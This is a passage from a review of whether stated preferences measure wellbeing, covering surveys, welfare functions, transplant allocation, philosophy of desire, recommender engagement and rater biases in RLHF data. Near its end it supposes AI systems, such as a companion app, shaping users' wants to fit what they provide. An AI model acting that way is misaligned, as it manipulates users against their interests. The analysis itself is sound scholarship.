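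The low weights on public goods may partly reflect the instructions. *Web Appendix for “What Do People Want?”* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that respondents were told to consider only what a change would mean for themselves and their loved ones. They were asked to imagine moving to one of two copies of Earth, both of which would continue to exist whichever they chose. This isolates a person's own interests better than a vote does, but it also removes most of the reasons to care about public goods.

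The researchers compared the weights with answers to simpler questions from people in the same pool. The logarithms of the weights correlated at 0.84 with ratings of how important each aspect was, 0.87 with ratings of how valuable a little more of it would be, and 0.93 with ratings of how much people would give up to get more of it. So people seem to answer consistently across question formats. These checks would not reveal a mistake that people make in every format, such as overestimating how much a higher income would improve their lives.

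The order of the aspects is probably more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. The formula assumes that 8 points count for eight times as much as 1. In the 2011 survey, however, an aspect that was "slightly higher" in an option had about three quarters as much influence as one that was "much higher". One explanation Benjamin and colleagues offer is that people notice which option is better on an aspect and pay less attention to how much better it is. If people did the same with points, the fitted weights would be too far apart. For example, if they reacted to the logarithm of the ratio of points half as strongly as the formula assumes, the true figure for children's health would be the square root of 67, or about 8.

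### Why trust hypothetical answers?

The method assumes that hypothetical choices are an unbiased measure of what people prefer. Benjamin and colleagues wrote in their first study that this assumption "is surely wrong", since people tend, for instance, to pick whatever sounds more respectable. They defend the method partly on the grounds that the alternative is to let experts decide what matters in other people's lives.

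They also argue that hypothetical answers may be better evidence of welfare than real behaviour. Someone thinking calmly about abstract options may give less weight to passing emotions, leave out preferences she is ashamed of, such as racist ones, and answer with the preferences she would like to have. If so, her answers will be closer to her idealised preferences than her everyday choices are.

Social status is a hard case for this argument. In the 2011 survey, power over other people, high relative income and social status all received weights near or below zero, although plenty of evidence shows that people care about their position. Perhaps respondents decided on reflection that status was not worth wanting, in which case the survey worked as its defenders hope. But they would have given the same answers if they wanted status and were unwilling to admit it.

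In the later study, the researchers tried to measure how much this matters by asking which aspects people would play down wanting because it might make them look bad. The ratings explained 15 percent of the variation in the logarithms of the weights, and removing their influence left the order of the aspects almost unchanged. But this adjustment could remove too much, because children's health may be both respectable to want and what parents want most. The latest abstract mentions estimates ranging from ones that take the answers at face value to ones that may correct too much.

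Benjamin and colleagues also cite an experiment on beef steaks, in which people exaggerated how much they would pay in total but not how much extra they would pay for a small improvement. This is encouraging because marginal utilities also concern small improvements. However, people know far more about buying steak than about trading their own mental health for their children's. The researchers recommend testing the method against real decisions in the few cases where people face similar trade-offs.

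### Overlapping aspects

An index that includes both "the happiness of your family" and "the overall wellbeing of you and your family" will count some improvements twice. Benjamin and colleagues propose detecting such overlaps by comparing the value of improving two aspects together with the sum of their values when each improves alone. Suppose a point of life satisfaction is worth 3 and a point of feeling that your life is worthwhile is worth 2, but gaining both is worth only 4. An index that added the two values would give 5, which is 1 too high. The researchers did not run this test, and the wording of the questions would need more work because the result depends on how people imagine the two improvements happening together.

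Overlap also limits what we can conclude from the low weight on life satisfaction. Respondents had to suppose that their life satisfaction rose while their health, family and finances stayed the same. Anyone who took this literally was valuing a rise in life satisfaction without improvements in most of the things that usually produce it. A low weight would then be unsurprising and would not show that life satisfaction is a poor summary of how someone's life is going.

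People seem to care more about happiness when they are asked to choose between whole lives. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier survey, by some of the same researchers, that asked 13,000 people in the UK and the US to choose between a life high in subjective wellbeing and low in something else, and a life with the reverse. On average, people preferred high subjective wellbeing to a high income, a good family life, a successful career or a good education. Health was the only alternative they usually preferred to it. These results don't contradict the estimates from small trade-offs, because the gap between high and low in these questions is much wider than a few points. But they make it risky to conclude from those estimates that people care little about happiness.

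### Weights that depend on the person's own condition

To find out why health did so well, Adler and colleagues asked about 4,000 people to choose between a life in which they felt happy but had poor physical health and one in which they did not feel happy but had excellent health. In other versions of the choice, subjective wellbeing meant being satisfied with life or doing worthwhile things. People chose the life high in subjective wellbeing about half the time (50.4 percent in the UK and 53.7 percent in the US).

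People who rated their own health as poor were about 34 percentage points more likely to choose the happy, unhealthy life for themselves than those who rated it as excellent, after allowing for age, income and other characteristics. Happier people also chose happiness more often. People over 60 were about 24 percentage points less likely than those under 30 to choose the happy, unhealthy life.

One possible reason is that people in good health don't realise how well others adapt to illness. The researchers told a random half of the sample that many people with chronic illness or disability adapt and live fulfilling lives. This raised the share of choices for the happy life by only about 4 percentage points in the UK and 7 in the US. If knowledge of adaptation were the whole explanation, people in poor health should also have made similar choices for themselves and for a friend. But the effect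 of their own health was about half as large in the UK when they chose for a friend, and it almost disappeared in the US.

Adler and colleagues suggest that people in poor health come to care less about health. This complicates building an index, because a person who stops caring about health after losing it may still be worse off without it. But the survey questioned each person only once, so it could also be that people who never cared much about their health looked after it less.

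In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin and colleagues separate two reasons why someone might have little of an aspect of wellbeing. An extra point should be worth a lot to her if circumstances prevent her from getting more, but little if she doesn't care about it. For many health and financial aspects, people with lower levels valued an extra point more, which suggests that circumstances matter most. This seems to conflict with what Adler and colleagues found, but both findings could be true, because a person with a chronic illness could value a small improvement in her health highly and still prefer her present life to a healthy but unhappy one.

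Average weights from the general public may be wrong for the people whom a policy is meant to help. Health agencies face the same problem when they ask the public to value states of health. Benjamin and colleagues found that weights varied far more within groups defined by age, sex or income than between them, so dividing people into such groups would not solve the problem. A modeller would do better to ask people about their own trade-offs, or at least about their current levels of the aspects of wellbeing being weighted.

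### From one person to many

With a separate index for each person, a policymaker still has to decide how to combine them. A *social welfare function* turns a list of individual utilities into a single number for the whole group. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, show how to infer such a function from a policymaker's past decisions. They consider the power-mean family,

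M = (a₁u₁^p + a₂u₂^p + … + a_nu_n^p)^(1/p),

where the u's are individual utilities, which must be positive, and the a's are the weights given to each person, which add up to 1. When p is 1, M is the average utility. As p falls, M depends more on the people who are worst off, until at minus infinity it equals the lowest utility in the group. At p = 0 the formula becomes a product, u₁^a₁ × u₂^a₂ × … × u_n^a_n.

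Suppose an official counts two people equally and must choose between a policy that gives them utilities of 9 and 1 and a policy that gives them 4 each. With p = 1, the first policy scores 5 and the second scores 4. With p = 0, the first scores only 3 and the second still scores 4. The policies tie at p = 1/2, so an official who picks the first must have a p above 1/2. Each further decision can narrow the range of possible values for p.

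If the weights on people are known, the number of decisions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. When the official picks the wrong policy a fraction ρ of the time, that number rises in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)². An error rate of 10 percent requires about 1.6 times as many decisions as no errors, and one of 40 percent requires 25 times as many.

The method also needs utilities that are comparable between people and have a meaningful zero, and surveys of trade-offs provide neither. If we add 10 to every utility in the example, the unequal policy gives 19 and 11 and the equal one gives 14 each. With p = 0, the unequal policy now scores higher, at about 14.5 against 14, although nobody's preferences have changed. Even with perfect data, the method would reveal only what the official thinks is fair, and the official might be wrong.

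### Choosing goals for heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people about the results of a whole system, whereas earlier researchers had usually asked which of two patients should get an organ. Zilberstein and colleagues object that the earlier questions confuse the means with the ends, which are how many people live, for how long, and who gets left out. In one comparison, 692 fewer people a year would die on the waiting list, but 95 fewer would receive a transplant.

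The study covered six goals, and a program chose each question to narrow down their possible weights, as in the method of Ge and colleagues. The 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, needed about 40 questions each. On average they gave a weight of 0.37 to the years of life gained per donor, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list and 0.12 to the share of waiting patients who get a transplant. They gave 0.10 and 0.09 to transplant rates for biologically and socio-economically disadvantaged patients, respectively, and 0.04 to the distance a heart has to travel.

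The fitted weights predicted 75.8 percent of each participant's answers to ten further questions, or 80 percent excluding those the participant found too close to call. For the 13 participants who had explained their answers in writing, the researchers also gave the explanations to language models, but none predicted better than the simple weights. Constant weights therefore seem adequate here, although the sample was only 26 people and did not systematically include patients or donors' families.

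The researchers averaged the participants' weights. This amounts to choosing p = 1 and treating each person's weights, scaled to add up to 1, as if they were in the same unit. The average hides some disagreement among participants, whose weights on waiting-list survival had a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20.

They then trained a program to allocate hearts so that it scored highly on the averaged utility function, and tested it in a simulation based on US records from 2019. It achieved 95 percent of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 percent for the current US policy. These scores depend on the weights, so they measure how well the program met the participants' goals, not whether those goals were right. Always choosing the patient predicted to gain the most years of life scored 92 percent, so most of the improvement over the current policy did not require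 a precise estimate of the other five weights.

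## Whether satisfying preferences makes people better off

The program that allocated hearts scored well on its participants' goals, and many earlier models predicted people's answers well. A modeller who treats such a score as a measure of wellbeing needs an argument that usually goes unstated: people say what they prefer, the model fits what they say, and people are better off when they get what they prefer, so the model's output measures how well off they are.

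The argument can fail at its first step, because people's answers express different kinds of preference. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish *welfare preferences*, which concern only how one's own life goes, from *all-things-considered preferences*, which also cover morality and other people. Many users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted short stories, but still think on reflection that nobody should offer one. Raters who compare chatbot responses usually express neither kind of preference, and the participants in the heart study were judging what should happen to patients they would never meet. A model can fit all of these answers equally well, but only welfare preferences are about the speaker's own good.

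Fitting a utility function to people's answers can also distort them, because the function can't represent someone who is unable to rank two options. Suppose someone can't decide between a career in law and one in music, and still can't decide after the law firm adds $1,000 to its offer. If the two careers had been exactly equal in utility, the extra money would have made law the better choice. Philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases, but one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another, so the model will wrongly represent the careers as nearly equal.

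Most of the dispute, however, is about whether people are better off when they get what they prefer.

### Getting what you want without being better off

A thirsty woman wants the glass of water in front of her, not knowing that it is contaminated. If she drinks it, she gets what she wanted and falls ill. Desire theorists reply that she wanted to quench her thirst safely, and wanted this glass only because she was mistaken about it. Many of them therefore count only informed desires, though this view has its own difficulties. The reply is convincing in this case, but it means that her answer to a survey would be only indirect evidence of the preference that counts, which is the one she would have if she knew about the contamination.

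Better information does not solve the problem of self-sacrifice. In a 1977 essay, the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy if the thought of torture makes you feel sick, so that you help its victims partly for your own sake. You act from commitment if the thought doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it. In that case you may knowingly choose what is worse for you. Yet if being better off means getting what you prefer, nobody who acts willingly can make a sacrifice. Desire theorists usually respond by counting only desires about one's own life, but it is hard to say which desires those are. The parents in *What Do People Want?* who put so much weight on their children's health may have wanted it partly for themselves and partly for the children, and we can't tell the proportions from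 their answers.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease. You strongly want him to recover, and years later he does, but you never hear of it. It seems absurd that his recovery made your life better. Restricting the theory to desires about one's own life deals with this case too. Some economists who measure welfare by people's desires instead count only what a person will at some point be aware of. But then a man whose wife deceives him for forty years is no worse off if he never finds out, which many desire theorists find as hard to accept as the claim that the stranger's recovery benefits you.

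Deprivation can also change what people want. The social theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about people who learn to want little because they can expect little. Nussbaum described women in rural India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, yet seemed to feel no anger until a government programme taught them to see their situation differently. A model fitted to their stated preferences before the programme would have assigned a low value to clean water.

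The desire theorist can say that these women lacked information and that their informed preferences were for clean water. That may well be true of them, but the same reply is less convincing for someone who knows exactly what she is missing and has stopped wanting it. Elster proposed to discount preferences that form without a person's awareness and to accept those she has deliberately cultivated. But a violinist who loses the use of a hand and gradually comes to love teaching did not plan the change, and few people would conclude that her love of teaching is a poor guide to what is good for her. To distinguish her case from the fox's, we seem to need some idea of what is good for people that doesn't come from their preferences. Sen and Nussbaum accept this, and judge how people are doing partly by what they are able to do and be. A committed desire theorist has to answer that clean water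 would do less for the women than we suppose if they really had stopped wanting it, with full information and without pressure.

Someone might also create a preference in order to satisfy it. In another of Parfit's examples, you take a drug that makes you wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose. The dose brings no pleasure, but you will always have a supply. You would satisfy thousands of very strong desires over your lifetime, yet hardly anyone would want such a life. Parfit suggested that a desire theorist should count *global* preferences, which are about one's life as a whole, and most people's global preference is to stay off the drug. This works as long as the person keeps that global preference. If she also comes to endorse the new life, her earlier and later selves disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when values truly change, the later preferences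 may be no better informed than the earlier ones. Averaging over a person's past, present and future selves requires weights, and none of those selves is neutral enough to choose them.

### Preferences as evidence

These replies make the desire theory more plausible, but the preferences it then relies on are not the ones a survey records. The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson argued in 2009 that economists should give up the claim that satisfying preferences constitutes welfare. On their *evidential view*, preferences indicate what is good for people when those people are judging their own good, are well informed, and are competent judges of the matter at hand. Someone who picks an apple over an orange probably meets all three conditions, but someone who picks a pension plan may be trying to benefit herself and still be a poor judge of which plan would do it.

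The hard cases are much less puzzling if preferences are treated as evidence of wellbeing. The woman with the contaminated water lacked information. The person who acted from commitment was not judging her own good, and neither were you when you hoped the stranger would recover. The women in Nussbaum's example may have been poor judges of what clean water would do for them. In each case the preference is weak evidence, and nobody has to invent a special kind of preference that would have been right.

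The modeller then has to find out who meets the conditions. This requires asking people which option would be better for them, which the survey with two copies of Earth roughly did and comparisons of chatbot responses usually do not. The data should also record whether people have experienced the options. Finally, the modeller needs some estimate of how well people judge each kind of question, because a Bradley-Terry model with the same β for everyone treats a choice of fruit and a choice of pension as equally good evidence. Few of the datasets behind current models contain this information.

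One objection is that we can't tell who judges their own good well unless we already know what is good for them. Hausman and McPherson think everyday knowledge is enough to see that a gambler who loses his house has chosen badly, without a theory of wellbeing. That seems right about the gambler, but everyday knowledge helps less with the two jobs in Denver, where the disagreement is about whether money and purpose can make up for lost sleep.

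### Choosing against one's own predicted happiness

The choice between those jobs was one of 13 scenarios that Benjamin and colleagues put to 2,699 people. In some, people chose between money and something else, such as time with friends or a shorter commute. In others, they chose between convenience and duty, or between an easy life and fame after death. The researchers based four scenarios on decisions that a group of students listed as the most important they had made in the past day, month and two years, and in their whole lives.

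Choices and predicted happiness agreed least in those four. When students had to choose between following their passion and taking a more practical career path, the two answers matched only 62 percent of the time, against 95 percent for the apple and the orange. Some 35 percent expected to be happier following their passion but would choose the practical career, and 3 percent did the reverse. In a choice between two colleges, 22 percent expected to be happier at the more sociable one but would choose the more selective one, and again 3 percent did the reverse. (These figures leave out students who expected no difference in happiness.)

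The students also rated how each option would affect eleven other aspects of life, such as their health and social status. Across all scenarios, predicted happiness alone explained 38 percent of the variation in choices, the other aspects alone explained 21 percent, and all twelve together explained 41 percent. The other aspects therefore added little on average, but in the career scenario they raised the share explained from 24 to 37 percent. The happiness of the student's family, a sense of purpose and social status each had more than half as much weight there as the student's own happiness.

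Christopher Hsee explains such gaps between choice and predicted happiness by saying that people overrate sensible-sounding reasons. If that is why the students chose the practical career, a model of wellbeing should follow their happiness predictions and ignore their choices. But the students may instead want more from life than happiness. In that case, their happiness predictions leave out some of what they want, and their choices are closer to what is good for them, at least according to desire theories of wellbeing.

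When asked directly, only 7 percent of the students said that any mismatches they had made were mistakes, and 23 percent thought they would regret them. These answers support the second reading less than they seem to, because a person who overrates sensible-sounding reasons will also find them sensible when asked again. Lack of self-control may explain some of the gap. In 28 percent of cases, people said they would choose one option but would want themselves to choose a different one. But the other aspects still helped to explain choices when the researchers left these cases out, or when they replaced the choices people expected to make with the ones they wanted themselves to make.

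Social pressure is a less likely explanation. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2010) argue in *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?*, an earlier version of the study, that it can't easily account for the pattern with money, since pressure to be respectable would probably push people towards the lower-paying job.

The answers to two small pilot questions are harder to explain as mistakes. In one, students chose whether they would rather have been born in 1950 or 1990. More of them chose 1990 while expecting that they would have been happier born in 1950 than chose 1950 while expecting that they would have been happier born in 1990. In the other, more students chose a world with expanded political and economic freedoms for women while expecting to be happier without those freedoms than did the reverse. It would be odd to tell a student who values those freedoms that she has miscalculated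 her own happiness, since she has already said that she isn't choosing them for her happiness.

On either reading, these choices are imperfect evidence of welfare. A student who chooses the practical career to please her parents may not be considering her own good at all. Another may choose it for a sense of purpose, and her choice may reflect her good better than her answer to any happiness question. Both would make the same choice, and often the same happiness prediction, so a modeller who wants to tell them apart has to ask about their reasons, as Benjamin and colleagues did with their eleven aspects.

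### When choosing is part of the outcome

Even an informed and competent person who knows her own good may be unable to reveal it through her choices. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, take an example from the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would love to have all of it, but she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she splits it equally. She would most like someone else to make the decision and give her everything. She can't choose that either, because she would still be responsible if she handed the decision to someone she knew would give her everything.

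In an early version of the paper, Bernheim and colleagues write this as a formula. Let u(x) be how much Norma wants an outcome for its own sake and v(x) how virtuous it is. If she feels guilty whenever she falls short of the most virtuous option available, her utility from choosing x is

u(x) − (highest available v − v(x)).

Suppose that keeping everything has u = 10 and v = 0, and that sharing has u = 5 and v = 8. Norma gets 10 − 8 = 2 if she keeps everything and 5 if she shares, so she shares. If someone else gives her the whole sum and she has no say, she gets 10. Another woman, Nora, feels no guilt and enjoys sharing. For her, keeping everything has u = 10, sharing has u = 13, and v is 0 for both. Nora also shares, but she would be worse off if someone gave her everything, because she would get 10 instead of 13.

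Only the sum of u and v affects what a person chooses, and both women have the same sums, 10 for keeping and 13 for sharing, so nobody could tell them apart from their choices. A government deciding on their behalf should still treat them differently. Bernheim and colleagues prove that adding data on choices between sets of options, such as whether to face the decision at all, doesn't solve the problem unless we assume that making those further choices evokes no feelings of its own, which we cannot test with choice data.

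Bernheim and colleagues object to simply asking Norma how happy she would be, because her rating would depend on how much weight the word "happy" gives to each of her feelings. A man might rate his hunger 3 out of 10 and his fatigue 6, where higher is better. If "happiness" suggests a full stomach to him, he may count hunger twice and report an average of 4. If "satisfaction" suggests energy, he may count fatigue twice and report 5. Neither rating shows how much he cares about food and rest.

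Their solution combines the two kinds of data. The researchers first ask people what feelings go with each option. They then estimate the weight of each feeling from people's choices, using a model much like Bradley-Terry. Finally, they ask about the same feelings in situations that people did not choose, and apply the weights to the answers. If Norma's choices show that she strongly dislikes guilt, and she reports no guilt when someone else decides, the model will score her as better off with the whole sum.

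In one study, 2,740 people recruited online divided small sums with a partner. In one round, a participant could take $2 and give the partner $2, or take $4 and leave the partner with nothing. In other rounds, a computer picked the split. Participants rated seven feelings in each round, including guilt, pride, happiness and overall satisfaction. Guilt and a sense of unfairness helped predict choices even among people who gave the same ratings for happiness and satisfaction, so neither of those ratings captured everything people cared about.

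The researchers converted the results into dollars. When the computer chose the split rather than the participants themselves, participants were better off by an average of $1.03 if the split was unequal and $0.37 if it was more equal. Because the difference is bigger for unequal splits, people's own choices make equality look better for them than it is when someone else imposes it. A planner who relied on those choices would overestimate the share of people who benefit from the more equal split by between 7 and roughly 15 percent, depending on the sums.

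These figures depend on what people knew. When the computer also displayed the option it had not selected, participants were no longer clearly better off having the computer pick the more equal split, although the gap for unequal splits was still $0.76. Choosing is not always a burden, either. In follow-up surveys about larger matters, such as penalties for withdrawing retirement savings early, people expected to benefit more from a measure if they could decide whether to take part.

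The solution also rests on a controversial idea of welfare. Bernheim and colleagues assume that people ultimately care only about their own states of mind, so Norma's friend matters to her only through how she feels about him. They admit that this rules out the lesson many people draw from Nozick's machine. The method corrects for the feelings that choosing produces, but not for bias in general, because its weights come from choices and will contain whatever errors people make in weighing one feeling against another.

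### Impulse and engagement

People choose what to watch or read on a video app or a news feed in a fraction of a second, and they may later wish they had chosen differently. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the app to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

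In their model, a user has a considered self, who wants a certain amount of content, and an impulsive self, who reacts to the last item. Each item is worth v on average to the considered self until she has had enough, and after each one there is a probability q that she still wants more. The time an item takes would have been worth W if spent elsewhere. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*, an item hooks the impulsive self, and the user continues whether or not she has had enough. The expected number of items in a session is

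1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the considered self's expected utility is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The last term in each formula covers the items she watches after she has had enough, which lengthen the session without benefiting her.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. With no moreishness (p = 0), the user watches 10 items on average and gains 10 units of utility. If the platform raises p to 0.8, she watches 14 items and gains 6. At p = 10/11, she watches 20 items and gains nothing. If p rises any further, she expects to lose by opening the app, so she quits altogether. If the platform instead keeps p at 0 and improves its content so that q rises to 0.95, she also watches 20 items but gains 20. A platform that measures only how long people stay can't distinguish this improvement from raising p to 10/11.

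The platform in this model aims only to make its users better off, but it treats viewing time as a measure of what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can vary only how moreish its content is, maximising viewing time leaves the user with zero utility. When more moreish content is also more enjoyable, viewing time and utility can rise together for a while before diverging, so removing everything tempting would also be a mistake. These results describe a simplified user and don't show how much of the time people spend on any real platform is unwanted.

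A user could try to train a recommendation algorithm by refusing what tempts her, and Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what that would take. Suppose a woman wants calm music while she works. She listens to 4 songs on average when the algorithm starts with calm music, but 10 when it starts with her favourite singer. An algorithm that maximises listening will keep offering the singer unless she refuses the singer more than 60 percent of the time. Each time she refuses, she gives up some music now for better recommendations later, which is worthwhile only to people who look far enough ahead. Shirali shows that they can look much less far ahead if they have a signal that takes a little extra effort, such as an additional click that means "not this". Such a click is close to a stated preference, and it carries information that listening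 time leaves out.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the considered self's preferences are the real ones. The evidential view partly supports this, since the considered self is at least trying to work out what is good for her, while the impulsive self is reacting to the last video she watched. But people can also be too strict with themselves. For example, someone who resolves every January to give up television may underestimate how much she benefits from an idle evening.

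### Preferences as a target for AI systems

Developers who train AI systems on human comparisons face the same problem, but a conversational system can also influence what its users come to want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through such interactions. A system could score equally well at satisfying expressed preferences by respecting its users or by shaping their wants to fit what it provides.

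Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. They accept that fitting a reward model works well enough for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people know how to trade cost against comfort. But if an assistant helps someone for years, many of her preferences will change. A developer could aim for her informed preferences, which would account for changes that come from learning, but not those that come from addiction, oppression or a real change in values. If the developer aims for whatever she prefers at the time, the system may do better by shifting her preferences towards ones that are easy to satisfy.

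They propose instead that each AI system should meet standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what its user wants, help her understand hard choices, and leave those choices to her. It would let her values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to help her harm others. In their view, developers already apply something like these standards when they ask raters which response is more helpful or less harmful, although the developers call this learning human preferences.

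A defender of preferences can answer that these standards have to come from somewhere. If they come from asking people how an assistant should behave, the answers are also stated preferences, which deprivation or manipulation can distort. If they come from experts, the experts will be deciding what is good for everyone else. An assistant also can't act in a user's interests without estimating what they are, and the user's own informed preferences are usually the best evidence available. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant much of this, since their assistant would still have to learn what each user prefers.

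The reply shows that nobody can build a model of wellbeing without preferences, but it supports using them only as evidence of wellbeing, not as the target. This matters in practice when a system has influenced the preferences it then satisfies. Suppose a companion app gradually leads a lonely man to prefer its company to that of his friends. The app has succeeded if the target is to satisfy his preferences. But a modeller who treats them as evidence has reason to discount them, because the app helped to produce them, and to look at what he wanted before he installed it and how the rest of his life is going.

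## How stated preferences go wrong

A modeller who treats stated preferences as evidence needs to know how reliable they are, but the answers alone rarely show this. Suppose that 73 percent of the people in a survey choose a $140,000 job over a job that allows more sleep. With β set to 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the $140,000 job 1 more unit of utility. But the 73 percent could result from random error, bias, a lack of opinions, different readings of the question or real differences between people, and each explanation would support a different conclusion about the jobs.

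### Five explanations for one percentage

If everyone is better off by 1 unit with the well-paid job and people make mistakes in the way the model assumes, the fitted gap is right, and more answers make it more precise. Its standard error is about 0.23 with 100 answers and 0.02 with 10,000. But people also misclick or stop reading, on easy questions as well as hard ones. If this reverses one answer in five, a true gap of 2 looks like a gap of 1, because 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2 is about 0.73. More answers would only make the modeller more confident in the wrong gap. These mistakes are easy to miss because they shrink the gaps between options without changing their order. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly reversed labels in a public dataset of chatbot comparisons before training reward models on it. Reversing 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points,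 but reversing 16 percent halved the average gap between preferred and rejected responses in the smaller of two models. In the larger model, halving the gap took 33 percent.

A systematic bias pushes people's answers in the same direction. The two jobs might be equally good for people, but 73 percent choose the one with the higher salary because they focus on pay. The fitted gap is then the true gap of 0 plus a bias of 1, and it would be the same in a survey of ten million people. Unlike random slips, a bias can cause the worse option to be ranked first.

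Some people have no opinion and answer anyway, perhaps because the form requires it. If 40 percent of the sample pick at random and the rest favour the money by 88 to 12, the total is again 73 percent. The gap shrinks just as it does with careless clicking. A researcher could find out what careless people prefer by questioning them again on a better day, but people with no opinion have no preference to find. If those people tend to tick the first box instead of picking at random, they also bias the total towards that option.

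People may also be answering different questions. Suppose half the sample imagine taking the job for a year to pay off their debts, and 96 percent of them choose the money, while the other half imagine a whole career and split evenly. Overall, 73 percent choose the money, which implies a gap of about 1. That is wrong for both questions, since the gap should be about 3.2 for the first and 0 for the second.

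Finally, the well-paid job may really be better for some people and worse for others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling their answers then amounts to a voting rule. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) measures the resulting error with 200 simulated people whose preferences came from a language model. The error is the angle between the fitted weights and the true average weights, where 0 degrees is a perfect match and 90 degrees means no relation. The standard RLHF method was off by 63 degrees, and an alternative way of fitting the same kind of data reduced this to 41. Researchers still dispute how bad the problem is in general. Gölz and colleagues proved in 2025 that the shortfall in average utility can grow exponentially with β. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF does decently by that standard if developers cap the rewards.

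More answers from new people therefore remove only the ordinary scatter. A second answer from the same people can tell a modeller more. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each answer as a sum:

answer = true value + difficulty of the item + tendency of the annotator + passing circumstances.

People who were tired may change their answer when asked again, and people without an opinion often will. But people who are biased, interpret the question differently, or have unusual needs tend to give the same answer again. To tell these last three groups apart, a researcher has to vary the wording, ask how they understood the question, or look at evidence other than their answers.

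Chew and colleagues also describe a version of the model in which the true value varies between annotators. The choice of version matters a great deal for wellbeing. If a modeller assumes that one of the two jobs is better for everybody, a woman who needs nine hours of sleep and says so every time will look like an annotator with a stable error.

Some rater tendencies affect only how people use the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) discuss severity, the habit of giving low scores, and centrality, the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. One advantage of asking for comparisons is that a severe rater marks both options down, so the difference between them remains.

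### Biases in judgements of wellbeing

Seven biases seem especially likely to distort a model of wellbeing. (Loss aversion and the overweighting of small probabilities also matter, mainly for questions about lotteries.)

**Framing.** In 1982, Barbara McNeil, Amos Tversky and colleagues asked patients, doctors and business students to imagine having lung cancer and choosing between surgery and radiation. Some read that, of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through it and 34 are alive after five years. Others read the same information as deaths: 10 die during or soon after surgery, and 66 die within five years. Nobody dies during radiation treatment, but 22 of 100 are alive after five years. Radiation was the choice of 18 percent of those who read the survival figures and 44 percent of those who read the mortality figures. In a Bradley-Terry model, this change in wording would reduce the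 advantage of surgery from 1.5 to 0.2 in log-odds.

The doctors were as susceptible to framing as the patients. The effect has also replicated fairly well. In 2014, the Many Labs project tested 36 samples on a similar problem by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, about a disease expected to kill 600 people, and found an effect about half the original size. It is less clear what the effect shows. David Mandel argued that same year that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", so the two wordings don't mean the same thing to them. The effect disappeared in his experiments when he wrote "exactly 200", though other researchers have disputed his explanation.

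**Preference reversal.** Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) had 173 students choose between pairs of bets and later name the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In a typical pair, one bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and the other a 33 percent chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. Seventy-three percent of the students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. A model fitted to these students' choices would therefore rank many of the bets in the opposite order from one fitted to their prices.

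The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected the students had no reason to think hard. In 1979 they paid people according to their decisions, and the reversals persisted. A common explanation is that people asked for a price start from the dollar prize because both are in dollars. If so, asking what people would pay for an extra hour of sleep may favour money in a way that asking them to choose does not. The question formats that Benjamin and colleagues compared gave similar weights, but none asked for a price.

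Stated preferences can be **insensitive to scope**. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds drown. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A modeller who divided these amounts by the number of birds would get 4 cents a bird from the first group and 0.04 cents from the last.

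The questionnaire's wording may partly explain this result, because it also described all three numbers as a small percentage of the bird population. The economist Richard Carson reviewed many similar surveys and found that people usually offer to pay more for a larger benefit, though the increase is often much less than proportional. If people respond as weakly to extra points of health or free time, the weights in *What Do People Want?* are too far apart.

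**Hypothetical bias.** Ronald Cummings and colleagues (1995) offered people an electric juicer at a fixed price. When the question was hypothetical, 41 percent said they would buy it, but only 11 percent of a similar group bought it when they had to pay. The juicer seems to be an extreme case. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) reviewed 28 studies and found that people typically said they would pay about 1.35 times what they actually paid.

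If people exaggerated everything by the same 35 percent, the ratios between the weights in a model would not change, and neither would its recommendations about what to trade for what. Uneven exaggeration can distort both. For example, people who want to seem generous may overstate what they would give up for strangers but not what they would give up for sleep.

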